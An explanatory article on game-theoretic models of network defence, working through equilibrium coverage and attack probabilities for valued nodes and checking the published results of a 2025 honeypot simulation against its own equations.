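# Attacker-defender games over networks of valued assets: how node value, exploit success and network size shape strategies and payoffs

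## What does a game between an attacker and a defender of valued nodes describe?

An attacker-defender game over a network is a mathematical model of a contest between an intruder, who wants to break into one of the network's computers, and a defender, who can guard only some of them. It belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Researchers use these games to work out how a defender should divide limited protection among computers of unequal importance, and where an intruder who reasons equally well would attack.

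The network's nodes are the things that the attacker can strike and the defender can protect, such as computers, servers and user accounts. Each node j has a value, V_j, which is the defender's loss if the attacker compromises it and, in most of these models, also the attacker's gain. The value need not be in money. Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, an early game between an intruder and a network administrator, measured most of the damage in minutes of repair work, such as ten minutes to remove a compromised account and restart the web server's software. They gave the theft of important financial data a reward of 999 to reflect its severity. Chen and Leneutre (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks*, expect an organisation to set the values in a risk assessment before it installs any detection system. All the values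 must be in the same unit because the calculation compares the nodes.

The attacker uses exploits, or methods of attack, and the game describes each one by two numbers. The success probability, P_j, is the chance that an attempt on an unprotected node j works. The exploit cost, C_j, is what the attempt costs the attacker whether or not it works. In the game, a deceptive email and a software flaw differ only in these two numbers. The expected damage of a node, w_j = V_j P_j, is its value times the success probability. For example, a node worth 30, attacked with an exploit that works seven times in ten, has an expected damage of 21.

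The defender can protect one node or a few. Protection may be a monitoring program or a patrol. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (Park and Dagher, 2025) simulates a game in which it is a honeypot, a decoy placed to catch an intruder. In the simplest version of the game, an attack on a protected node always fails, so the attacker loses the cost of the exploit and gains nothing.

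### Two nodes and one unit of protection

The smallest network that poses a real problem has two nodes. Suppose node A, a customer database, is worth 30, and node B, a mail server, is worth 20. An attack on an unprotected node succeeds with probability 0.7, so the expected damage is 21 at A and 14 at B if they are unprotected. Each attempt costs the attacker 3, and the defender has one unit of protection. Both players know these numbers, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

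A strategy is a complete course of action. Here the defender chooses whether to protect A or B, and the attacker chooses whether to strike A or B. A player's payoff is their benefits minus their costs. A payoff matrix is a table of the payoffs for every combination of strategies. In the matrix below, each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
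|---|---|---|
| **Defender protects A** | 0, −3 | −14, 11 |
| **Defender protects B** | −21, 18 | 0, −3 |

If the defender guards B and the attacker targets A, the defender loses 21 on average and the attacker gains 21 minus the 3 spent on the exploit. If both pick the same node, the defender loses nothing and the attacker loses the 3.

If the defender guards the database because it is worth more, an attacker who learns of this goes to the mail server and gains 11, while the defender loses 14. If the defender then protects the mail server instead, the attacker returns to the database and gains 18, while the defender loses 21. The defender then goes back to guarding the database, and the cycle repeats. Similarly, an attacker who always strikes the same node will soon find it protected every time. Chen and Leneutre conclude that, in networks of any size, a rational attacker never simply goes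 for the most valuable node, because such an attack is easy to defend against.

A single fixed choice is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy, a choice made at random according to fixed probabilities, avoids the chase. Williams (1954) explains why in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer on game theory for general readers from the American research institute RAND. The only sure way to keep a clever, well-informed opponent from learning a player's next move is to let a chance device decide it, because then even the player does not know it in advance. Using a die to decide how to protect a database need not be irresponsible, because, as Williams argues, all the careful thought has already gone into the payoffs and the odds, and the die only carries out the result.

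Two sets of probabilities then describe the game. The coverage probability, x_j, is the chance that the defender is protecting node j when the attack comes, and the attack probability, y_j, is the chance that the attacker strikes node j. Each side compares mixtures by their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin. An attack on A then meets no protection half the time and does 10.5 of damage on average, while an attack on B does 7. The attacker will strike A every time, and the defender will lose 10.5 per attack. That is better than the 14 lost by always guarding A, but there is room for improvement, because B has more cover than it needs. The defender should shift cover from B to A for as long as A remains the more attractive node. Shifting too far makes B the better target: with coverage of 0.7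 on A, an attack on B does 9.8. The best point is the one at which the attacker has no preference, which means that the attacker's expected payoffs are equal:

21(1 − x_A) − 3 = 14(1 − x_B) − 3.

The defender has one unit of protection, so x_B = 1 − x_A. The equation reduces to 21 = 35 x_A, so the defender protects A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. An attack on either node then does 8.4 damage on average, and the attacker nets 5.4.

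The attacker's probabilities follow from the same reasoning applied to the defender. A defender who protects A leaves B open and loses 14 y_B on average. A defender who protects B leaves A open and loses 21 y_A on average. If these losses differed, the defender would always choose the option with the smaller loss. They are equal when 14(1 − y_A) = 21 y_A, so the attacker strikes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and the defender loses 8.4 on average whichever node is protected.

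Game theorists call this pair of mixtures a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In their survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*, Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013) define it as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response, meaning it earns that player the most given what the others are doing. The defender's expected damage per attack at equilibrium, here 8.4, is the equilibrium loss, L.

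The attacker strikes the less valuable node more often because the defender guards the more valuable one more closely. Williams solves a military problem of the same form, in which one side has two installations, one worth three times the other, and can defend only one. The defender should protect the more valuable installation three times as often as the other, and the attacker should use the same odds in favour of the lesser one.

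At equilibrium, with coverage of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the attacker earns 5.4 from striking A, B or any mixture of the two, and so has no direct reason to strike them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker keeps to those probabilities because the defender can respond to a change. If the attacker struck A 60 per cent of the time, a defender who noticed could always protect A, and the average loss would fall to 14 × 0.4 = 5.6. The defender's mixture also provides a guarantee. It holds the average loss to 8.4 against any attacker, so the defender gains nothing when the attacker chooses badly.

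The guarantee holds even if the attacker learns the odds. Williams points out that a player must keep secret only the choice for each play, and can reveal every past choice and the probabilities. An attacker who knows that the defender covers the database 60 per cent of the time still expects 5.4 from either node.

The defender's loss of 8.4 is an average over many attacks. When both sides play their equilibrium odds, the attacker gets into the database with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 11 per cent, and the defender then loses 30. The attacker gets into the mail server about 25 per cent of the time, and the defender then loses 20. In the remaining 64 per cent of attacks the defender loses nothing. The average is a sound guide only for a player who can survive a run of heavy losses. Williams illustrates this with two gambles that both average zero, one with stakes of 1 and the other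 with stakes of 1,000. A player who would be ruined by losing 1,000 has good reason to prefer the smaller stakes, and Williams's remedy is to correct the payoffs to reflect how bad ruin would be for that player.

### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. The two-node game is not quite zero-sum, because the defender loses 8.4 and the attacker gains only 5.4. The difference of 3 is the cost of the exploit, which the attacker bears and the defender never receives. Here the difference doesn't affect how either player should play. Williams shows that adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the best odds, and adding 3 to each of the attacker's payoffs makes them the exact negatives of the defender's.

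Unequal attack costs change the defender's strategy. Suppose an attempt on the database costs 6.5, while an attempt on the mail server still costs 3. The attacker's payoffs balance when 21(1 − x_A) − 6.5 = 14 x_A − 3, which gives x_A = 0.5. The defender can protect the database less, because the higher cost of attacking it already discourages the attacker. The attack probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.6 because they depend only on the defender's losses, which have not changed. In an equilibrium of this kind, each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs, and the same holds in the general formula for many nodes.

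Researchers have other reasons for using non-zero-sum games. Lye and Wing used one because some steps in their game harmed the administrator more or less than they benefited the intruder. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that a terrorist may care about a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the people defending it. Non-zero-sum games are somewhat less convenient mathematically, because the main ways of defining a solution may give different answers, whereas they all give the same answer in a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

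### Randomising as a division of effort

A monitoring program that spends 36 minutes of every hour on the database and 24 on the mail server covers each node as well as choosing between them at random with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, as long as the attacker cannot tell which node it is watching at a given moment. Chen and Leneutre's defender likewise monitors nodes with probabilities whose sum may not exceed a fixed monitoring budget. When that limit binds, they treat the game as a problem of allocating a scarce resource. In *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003), a Bell Labs paper, the defender inspects a portion of the packets, the small units in which data travels, on selected links of a network. The defender must stay within a total sampling budget, while the intruder picks paths that make detection least likely.

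Williams gives an everyday example. A vendor at a baseball stadium has $250 to spend on umbrellas, which sell in the rain, and sunglasses, which sell in the sun. The best mixed strategy is to choose at random between stocking up for rain and stocking up for sun, at odds of five to four. The vendor instead spends five-ninths of the money on rainy-day goods and four-ninths on sunny-day goods, and makes $72.22 whatever the weather. A network defender can safely divide effort in this way instead of randomizing only if half the effort gives half the protection. A regular schedule is also no substitute for chance, because an attacker who works out the timetable is back to facing a fixed choice.

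### Where the games come from

These models descend from a game that the French mathematician Émile Borel published in 1921. HET Website's *Émile Borel, 1871-1956* credits him with the abstract notions of a strategic game and a mixed strategy. In Borel's game, two players each divide a fixed resource over several contests without seeing the other's division, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Gross and Wagner gave the game its current name in a 1950 RAND memorandum, *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*. In their version, Colonel Blotto and an enemy send forces to hills of different value, and the larger force takes each hill.

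In their solution for three hills and equal armies, Blotto sends everyone to one hill if it is worth more than the other two together. If the hills are closer in value, he draws a triangle whose side lengths equal the hills' values, picks a point inside it by a particular random procedure, and joins the point to the corners. This makes three smaller triangles, and he divides his troops in proportion to their areas. The network games also have unequal prizes and a need to randomise. The main difference is that Blotto's enemy also splits an army over the hills, whereas the attacker in the basic network model picks one node.

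Computer scientists began using this approach seriously in the 2000s. Lye and Wing modeled an intruder moving step by step through a small network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. A later model is closer to the two-node game, with an attacker and a defender who each divide limited effort among nodes that hold different amounts of what Chen and Leneutre call security assets. In 2013 Manshaei and colleagues surveyed dozens of such models, on problems from radio jamming to intrusion detection. Most of the models have one attacker and one defender, usually in a zero-sum game.

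The theory's best-known practical use is at airports. Korzhyk and colleagues describe ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport used to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS, which the US Federal Air Marshals Service used to assign armed marshals to flights. Such applications are based on a model called a security game. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is covered and one for each side if it is not. The only firm requirement is that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The nodes of a network can be treated directly as targets in this model.

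Someone planning an attack on an airport may study the patrols before choosing a target. The designers of these systems therefore used a different solution, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy first and the attacker observes it before choosing. It is named after Heinrich Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets in which one firm moves first and another reacts. A defender often cannot know whether the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The class includes games in which each unit of protection covers one target at a time. The two-node game is one of these, and both solutions give its nodes coverage of 0.6 and 0.4. The two solutions can differ when the attacker may strike several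 targets at once.

In *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) derived formulas for a version of the basic model in which a ground force must shield its tanks from enemy drones, and the drones' commander knows the probability that each tank is protected. The formulas work for any number of tanks, but only when the rewards and costs keep every probability between 0 and 1.

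## What did a simulation of such a game find?

In 2025, Park and Dagher simulated three networks, the smallest being the one with a database worth 30 and a mail server worth 20. When the attacker's best exploit on both nodes is phishing, with a success probability of 0.7 and a cost of 3, their model reduces to the game solved above. They also included five other exploits, networks of three and four nodes, and 1,000 random variations of each network. They published the average strategies and payoffs of both sides, but some of these numbers are inconsistent with the model, which can be checked with a calculator.

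### The payoffs

The attacker starts at an entry node linked directly to every other node and makes a single move, choosing one node to attack and one exploit to use. Breaking into one node doesn't give access to another. Park and Dagher assume that the attacker knows every node's value, because intruders can learn part of a network's layout by scanning it. The defender places one honeypot on one of the links.

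Sayed, Rahman and colleagues note in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) that any contact with a honeypot is suspicious because it has no legitimate use, so real honeypots detect intruders as well as wasting their time. The simulated honeypot works more like a perfect lock on one link, and the defender learns nothing from it that would help in a later round.

With V for the total value of all the nodes and C_H for the cost of the honeypot, the payoffs when the attacker strikes node j are:

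| Position of the honeypot | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| On node j | V − C_H | −C_j |
| On another node | V − V_j P_j − C_H | V_j P_j − C_j |

The defender's payoff is the value of the whole network, V, minus the cost of the honeypot, C_H, and minus the expected damage if the honeypot is in the wrong place. Since V − C_H appears in both rows, it has no effect on where the defender should put the honeypot. It only makes the defender's payoffs large and positive, whereas the earlier two-node game counted only losses.

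Other models define payoffs differently, so a defender's payoff of 39 in one model can't be compared with a payoff in another. Sayed and colleagues use a zero-sum game in which the attacker follows a path through several nodes and the defender earns a reward, scaled by node value, for each step that meets a honeypot. In a companion paper, *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025), the defender faces several attackers on networks of 100 to 500 nodes and gains a node's value by catching an intruder there.

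### The exploits and the runs

Park and Dagher gave the attacker six exploits. They say the numbers reflect several security scenarios, but the numbers are not based on measurements. The last two columns below show the attacker's payoff function applied to the two-node network.

| Exploit | Success probability | Cost | Net gain on an unprotected node worth 30 | Net gain on an unprotected node worth 20 |
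|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 0.8 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Phishing | 0.7 | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| SQL injection | 0.6 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Malware | 0.4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Ransomware | 0.3 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| Cryptography | 0.2 | 10 | −4 | −6 |

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access, and SQL injection means sending commands to a database through an input such as a web form. "Cryptography" is Park and Dagher's label for the hardest and most expensive attack. In their introduction, they describe the probabilities as the likelihood that an attacker uses an exploit, but in their equations and list of exploits they use them as the chance that the exploit works. The payoffs make sense only under the second reading.

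The honeypot costs 7. The three networks each have a total value of 50, with nodes worth 30 and 20; 25, 15 and 10; and 20, 15, 10 and 5.

In each run, the program randomly assigns each node between one and four of the exploits. For each node, the attacker keeps the exploit with the highest net gain, V_j P_j − C_j. The program then fills in the payoff matrices, finds the Nash equilibria and records the strategies and payoffs. Park and Dagher average these results over 1,000 runs.

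They used a geometric method to find the equilibria. Nashpy's *Vertex enumeration*, a page in the documentation of a Python library for game theory, describes an algorithm of this type, and von Stengel (2021) gives a textbook treatment in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*. Each player's possible mixtures of strategies, together with the best payoff the opponent can get against them, form a many-sided solid. Each corner of the solid is labelled with the strategies that the player leaves unused and the opponent's strategies that are best responses. The program takes one corner from each solid and checks whether their labels together cover every strategy in the game. If they do, every strategy is either unused or a best response, so the pair is an equilibrium.

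The random assignment makes every run a different game. Suppose the database is open only to malware and the mail server only to social engineering. The expected damage is 12 at the database and 16 at the mail server, and the attack costs are 5 and 4. Equalizing the attacker's payoffs from the two nodes gives the database a coverage probability of 11/28, about 0.39, so the defender mostly guards the mail server. The averages mix many such games, and a defender who knew which exploits worked on which nodes would have no reason to play the average strategy.

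### Where each side put its effort

Park and Dagher report the average strategies, the average payoffs and the computing times twice, "with heuristics" and "without heuristics", and never define the term. The average strategies with heuristics were:

| Network | Node value | Coverage probability | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes | 30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Two nodes | 20 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
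| Three nodes | 25 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Three nodes | 15 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Three nodes | 10 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Four nodes | 20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Four nodes | 15 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Four nodes | 10 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Four nodes | 5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Without heuristics no probability moves by more than 0.03. The two-node strategies are close to those of the game with phishing on both nodes.

In all three networks, the defender gives more protection to more valuable nodes. The most valuable node gets at least half of the protection, and the node worth 5 gets almost none. The attacker, by contrast, often favors less valuable nodes. In the three-node network, the attacker is 50% more likely to strike the node worth 10 than the node worth 25. In the four-node network, the attack probability rises as value falls from 20 to 15 to 10, then drops to 0.07 for the node worth 5. Park and Dagher attribute this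 pattern to the attacker looking for weakly defended nodes. That explains the rise but not the drop, since the node worth 5 is the least defended.

Park and Dagher also counted how often each exploit was the attacker's best choice for each node in the four-node network without heuristics. Social engineering and phishing led on most nodes, malware and SQL injection were less common, and ransomware and cryptography were rare. Social engineering dominated on the nodes worth 20 and 15. On the nodes worth 10 and 5, phishing overtook it and malware became more common, because an exploit's low cost matters more when there is less to win. The counts describe the best exploit for each node whether or not the attacker struck it, so they are weak evidence for Park and Dagher's statement that valuable nodes attract more frequent exploit attempts. The two most valuable nodes receive 57 per cent of the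 attacks under their attack probabilities, but the most valuable node receives 26 per cent, less than either of the next two.

### What happened when the numbers changed

Park and Dagher varied one exploit's success probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, held the other five fixed, and averaged 1,000 runs at each setting. As the exploit became more reliable, the defender's payoff fell and the attacker's rose. Phishing and social engineering affected the payoffs most. Both take few resources, so an attacker who can't rely on one of them has to switch to a clearly worse exploit.

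According to Park and Dagher, the defender's payoff fell more slowly in larger networks and the attacker's rose faster. This combination is odd because, under the payoff functions, the attacker gains all the damage the defender suffers. The attacker's payoff can therefore rise faster than the defender's falls only if the attacker is also moving to cheaper exploits.

They then varied the cost of exploits from 0 to 10. The attacker's payoff fell substantially, as expected, and the defender's fell slightly. The payoff functions don't explain the defender's decline. If the cost of every exploit rises by the same amount, the attacker's preferences between nodes and the equilibrium odds don't change, so the defender's loss should stay the same. If some attacks stop being worth making, the defender should do better.

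As the honeypot's cost rose, the defender's payoff fell and the attacker's hardly changed. Park and Dagher attribute the defender's loss to resources diverted from other defences, and the attacker's steady payoff to a defence that becomes less effective as honeypots get more expensive. Their model contains neither mechanism. It subtracts the honeypot's cost from every one of the defender's payoffs, so the cost can't change what either side does, and each extra unit of cost lowers the defender's payoff by exactly one unit.

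The result would be different if the defender could choose to go without a honeypot. Park and Dagher list "no-allocation" among the defender's options but leave it out of their payoff matrices. In the two-node phishing game, the honeypot prevents 8.4 of damage on average at the equilibrium odds, so it is worth buying at a cost of 7 but not at 10. In the new equilibrium at a cost of 10, the defender puts the honeypot on the database one time in three and otherwise goes without, and the attacker's payoff rises from 5.4 to 11. If the simulated defender always had to buy a honeypot, the attacker's payoff would stay flat however much the honeypot cost.

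### Do the payoffs add up?

The average payoffs were:

| Number of nodes | Version | Defender | Attacker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With heuristics | 39.02 | 3.10 | 42.12 |
| 3 | With heuristics | 39.95 | 2.30 | 42.25 |
| 4 | With heuristics | 40.24 | 1.93 | 42.17 |
| 2 | Without heuristics | 39.47 | 2.64 | 42.11 |
| 3 | Without heuristics | 40.19 | 2.13 | 42.32 |
| 4 | Without heuristics | 40.49 | 1.78 | 42.27 |

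As the number of nodes grows, the defender's payoff rises and the attacker's falls. The change in the defender's payoff looks tiny because the defender starts with 43 before any attack, which is the network's value of 50 less 7 for the honeypot. With heuristics, the defender's loss from that starting point falls from 3.98 to 2.76, or by almost a third. Park and Dagher conclude that more nodes dilute the attacker's efforts.

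The last column, which is not in their paper, shows a problem. Adding the two payoffs in either row of the payoff functions cancels the expected damage and leaves V − C_H − C_j. With V at 50 and C_H at 7, the payoffs in every cell of every matrix must add up to 43 minus the cost of the exploit used, so the average payoffs must add up to 43 minus the average exploit cost. The published payoffs add up to between 42.11 and 42.32, which implies an average exploit cost between 0.68 and 0.89. But the cheapest exploit costs 3, so no sum should be above 40.

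The average cost would be lower if the attacker sometimes chose not to attack. Park and Dagher mention "no attack" as an option, though it is also missing from the matrices. But to bring the average cost down to 0.88 in the two-node network, the attacker would have to abstain at least 70 per cent of the time, and an attacker who expects a profit against the defender's equilibrium odds never abstains. Such profitable games are common. If a node is equally likely to get one, two, three or four exploits, and all sets of the same size are equally likely, a node has phishing or social engineering available in two runs out of three, and both nodes have at least one of the two in four runs out of nine. In those runs the attacker nets between 5.4 and 5.6 at equilibrium and the exploit costs at least 3, so these runs alone bring the average cost to at least 1.33.

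The same assumption lets us work out the whole two-node simulation by hand. The exploits rank in the same order by net gain on both nodes, so each exploit has the same chance of being the best one on either node: 41.7 per cent for social engineering, 25 for phishing, 14.6 for SQL injection, 8.8 for malware, 5.8 for ransomware and 4.2 for cryptography. Six possible best exploits on each of two nodes give 36 possible games. Solving each game and weighting it by its chance gives an average payoff of 2.61 to an attacker who must always strike somewhere, even at a loss. Park and Dagher report 2.64 without heuristics. If the attacker can drop any exploit that has a negative payoff even on an unprotected node, and take zero, the average becomes 3.10, which matches their figure with heuristics.

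The undefined heuristics are very probably a condition stated elsewhere in the paper, that the attacker goes ahead only if V_j P_j − C_j is at least zero. This also explains why the heuristics raise the attacker's payoff in every network. Park and Dagher consider the heuristic version slightly more efficient and effective. Their timings support the efficiency claim, since computing time grew exponentially with network size without heuristics and roughly linearly with them. But the defender's payoff is lower with heuristics in all three networks.

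The error seems to be in the defender's payoffs. The defender averages about 36 across the 36 games in both versions, 3 to 4 less than the published 39.02 and 39.47. With phishing on both nodes the defender's payoff is 43 − 8.4 = 34.6, and most of the other likely pairs of exploits give something similar. Nothing in the paper explains the difference. The error doesn't reverse the trend, at least in the simplest case. With phishing on every node, the defender's equilibrium payoff is 34.6 for two nodes, 36.2 for three and 36.5 for four, while the attacker's is 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5.

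Park and Dagher contradict that trend when they discuss exploit costs, writing that the attacker's payoff is lowest with two nodes and highest with four. In their payoff tables, it falls from 3.10 with two nodes to 1.93 with four when heuristics are used, and from 2.64 to 1.78 without them. The cost experiment sets exploit costs differently from the main one, which might change the amounts, but they give no reason why it would reverse the order. The tables are more trustworthy on this point because the attacker's two-node payoffs can be reproduced from the equations and the phishing example shows the same trend.

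Four findings remain usable after checking. The defender gives more protection to more valuable nodes, while attacks mostly don't follow node value, though they avoid the least valuable node in the largest network. The two players' payoffs move in opposite directions as the success probability of the best exploits changes. The defender also appears to benefit from having more nodes, based on three networks with the same total value.

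## How do node values shape the two sides' mixed strategies?

Park and Dagher's simulated defender guarded the most valuable nodes most closely, while the attacker usually attacked other nodes. Both patterns follow from a solution that can be worked out by hand. In its simplest version, the defender has one unit of protection and every exploit costs the attacker the same amount, C.

### The general solution

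Number the nodes in order of expected damage, with w_1 the largest. When the defender covers node j with probability x_j, an attack on it does w_j(1 − x_j) of damage on average, and the attacker nets that amount minus C. A rational attacker strikes only the nodes where this net gain is highest. Those nodes form the attack set, and k is their number. Because C is the same everywhere, an attack on any node in the set does the same average damage, which is the equilibrium loss, L:

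w_j(1 − x_j) = L, which gives x_j = 1 − L/w_j.

Cover on a node outside the attack set prevents nothing, since nobody attacks there. The defender therefore spends the whole unit inside the set, and the coverage probabilities of its k nodes add up to 1. Adding the k equations for x_j gives k − LH = 1, where H is the sum of 1/w_j over the attack set. Therefore

L = (k − 1)/H.

The attack probabilities come from the defender's payoffs. Protecting node j saves the defender y_j w_j on average. If that saving were larger at one node than at another, the defender would shift cover toward it, and the mixture would not be an equilibrium. So y_j w_j is the same for every node in the set, and since the attack probabilities add up to 1,

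y_j = (1/w_j)/H.

Expected damage is 21 for the database and 14 for the mail server, so H is 1/21 + 1/14, or about 0.119. As before, the formulas give L = 8.4, coverage of 0.6 for the database and 0.4 for the mail server, and attack probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

The search for k starts with the two most damaging nodes and compares the L computed for them with the expected damage of the next node. If that damage is higher than L, an attacker would rather strike the unprotected node than any node in the set, so it joins the set and L goes up. The search ends at the first node whose expected damage is no higher than L.

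Unequal exploit costs change the coverage formula but not the attack formula. If E is the attacker's net gain at equilibrium and C_j is the cost of attacking node j, coverage becomes x_j = 1 − (E + C_j)/w_j, and E = (k − 1 − S)/H, where S is the sum of C_j/w_j over the attack set. Nodes join the attack set in order of w_j − C_j, so an expensive exploit can keep a valuable node out of it.

### A network of four nodes

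Park and Dagher's largest network has four nodes, A, B, C and D, worth 20, 15, 10 and 5. If phishing costs 3 and works on each node with probability 0.7, the expected damage is 14, 10.5, 7 and 3.5, respectively.

With only A and B in the attack set, L is 6. Node C would do 7 unprotected, so it joins, and L rises to 6.46. Node D would do only 3.5, so it stays out. The solution is:

| Node | Value | Expected damage if unprotected | Coverage probability | Attack probability | Average damage per attack |
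|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 6.46 |
| B | 15 | 10.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 6.46 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 6.46 |
| D | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Applying the formulas to all four nodes without first searching for k would give node D a coverage probability of −0.44. The limits that Iqbal and colleagues place on rewards and costs rule out such impossible probabilities.

Coverage rises much more than proportionally with node value. Node A is worth twice as much as node C but gets seven times the coverage. The share of time a node spends exposed, 1 − x_j = L/w_j, is inversely proportional to its value. Node A is exposed 46 per cent of the time and node C 92 per cent, or twice as long.

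Simpler rules do worse against an attacker who knows the odds and picks the best node:

| Rule | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Attacker's best target | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the most valuable node | 1, 0, 0, 0 | B | 10.5 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 each | A | 10.5 |
| Shares in proportion to value | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | A | 8.4 |
| Equilibrium | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08, 0 | A, B or C | 6.46 |

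With no protection the loss would be 14, so the equilibrium odds avert a little over twice as much damage as either of the first two rules. A sensible manager might choose the proportional rule, and it is exactly right on a two-node network, where 1 − L/w_1 reduces to w_1/(w_1 + w_2). It fails on the four-node network because it assigns 0.1 to node D and 0.2 to node C while node A remains the best target.

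### Why some nodes stay bare

A defender may find it hard to justify leaving a node unprotected. Chen and Leneutre give the strongest argument for doing so. They call the attack set the "sensible target set" and the nodes outside it self-secured, and they prove that a rational attacker will not strike self-secured nodes whatever the defender does.

The equilibrium coverage of A, B and C adds up to 1, so however the defender allocates one unit, at least one of those nodes gets no more cover than it has at equilibrium. An attack on that node does at least 6.46 of damage on average, while an attack on D does at most 3.5. The attacker therefore always has a better target than D, and cover on D is wasted. If the attacker strikes D by mistake, the defender's average loss is 3.5 instead of 6.46.

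By the same reasoning, the defender should protect D only if its expected damage exceeds 6.46, which would require a value above 9.23, almost double its present value. A small error in valuing D therefore does no harm. An error in valuing C could matter more, because C's expected damage of 7 is just above the loss of 6 that the defender would face with only A and B in the set. If C were worth 8 instead of 10, the defender would leave it unprotected too.

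Chen and Leneutre define the quasi-sensible set as the nodes whose unprotected payoff exactly equals the payoff from the sensible ones. The attacker neither gains nor loses by attacking these nodes, so when they exist the attack probabilities have more than one solution, although the coverage is still unique.

### Why the attacker strikes the less valuable nodes more often

Within the attack set, a node's attack probability is inversely proportional to its expected damage. Node C receives 46 per cent of the attacks and node A 23 per cent. With these probabilities, as on the two-node network, the defender gains nothing by changing its plan, because a unit of protection saves an average of 3.23 at each of A, B and C.

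In equilibrium, each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. If the defender's loss from a compromised node rose while the attacker's gain stayed the same, the attacker would strike that node less often and the defender would protect it as often as before.

Park and Dagher explain their attacker's behaviour differently, as an attempt to exploit "the weakest links in the network". But at equilibrium every node in the attack set gives the attacker the same expected payoff, so none is a weakest link. An attack on C succeeds about twice as often as one on A, 65 per cent of the time against 32, but wins half as much. D is the least protected node, but an attacker who targeted it would net 0.5 instead of 3.46. For the same reason, the simulated attack probability dropped sharply at the node worth 5, which enters the attack set only in the runs where the random draw of exploits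 leaves the others hard to attack.

*Efficient Network Protection Games Against Multiple Types of Strategic Attackers*, by Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy, compares an intruder who wants to do the most damage with one who only wants to get in somewhere and values every node alike. The second intruder attacks whichever node is easiest to enter, so an unprotected node would draw every attack. If protection is free and works equally well everywhere, the defender in equilibrium protects each of the four nodes with probability 0.25. The intruder attacks them with probabilities 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48, with node D attacked most often.

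To use the formulas, a defender therefore has to know how the attacker values the nodes. The defender's own values give the right coverage only if the attacker shares them.

### The ORIGAMI algorithm

Security planners need the same calculation for many targets and many units of protection, with four payoffs per target. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, developed methods for problems such as assigning air marshals to thousands of flights, which have too many possible assignments to list. One of these methods, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), finds the attack set directly. It works on any security game in which each unit of protection can cover any one target.

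It rests on three observations. Extra cover on a target outside the attack set changes neither side's payoff. Enlarging the attack set, with the cover on its existing members unchanged, cannot hurt the defender, because the model assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers. And if the attacker is to get no more than some payoff E, each target that would pay more than E when unprotected needs a coverage of at least

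(unprotected payoff − E) / (unprotected payoff − protected payoff).

The algorithm sorts the targets by the attacker's payoff when they are unprotected. Starting with the highest, it adds just enough cover to lower that target's payoff to the second target's. It then adds cover to both, keeping their payoffs equal, until they match the third. It continues this way until one of two things happens.

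In one case, too little protection remains to lower the attacker's payoff across the whole set to that of the next target. The algorithm then spreads what is left over the set in proportion to 1/(unprotected payoff − protected payoff), which keeps the payoffs equal. In the other, some target reaches full cover. Its payoff to the attacker can't fall any further, so the algorithm sets the cover of the other targets in the set to match that payoff.

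On the four-node network, the attacker's net gains are 11, 7.5, 4 and 0.5 on unprotected nodes and −3 on a protected one. The steps are:

| Step | Attacker's best net gain | Coverage of A | B | C | D | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bring A level with B | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bring A and B level with C | 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
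| Spread the remainder | 3.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Bringing A, B and C level with D would take another 1.08 units, but only 0.17 is left, so the loop ends there. The stopping test in Kiekintveld and colleagues' printed pseudocode is wrong. It is met on the first pass, so the loop would end before assigning any cover. Anyone programming the method should follow the description in their text instead.

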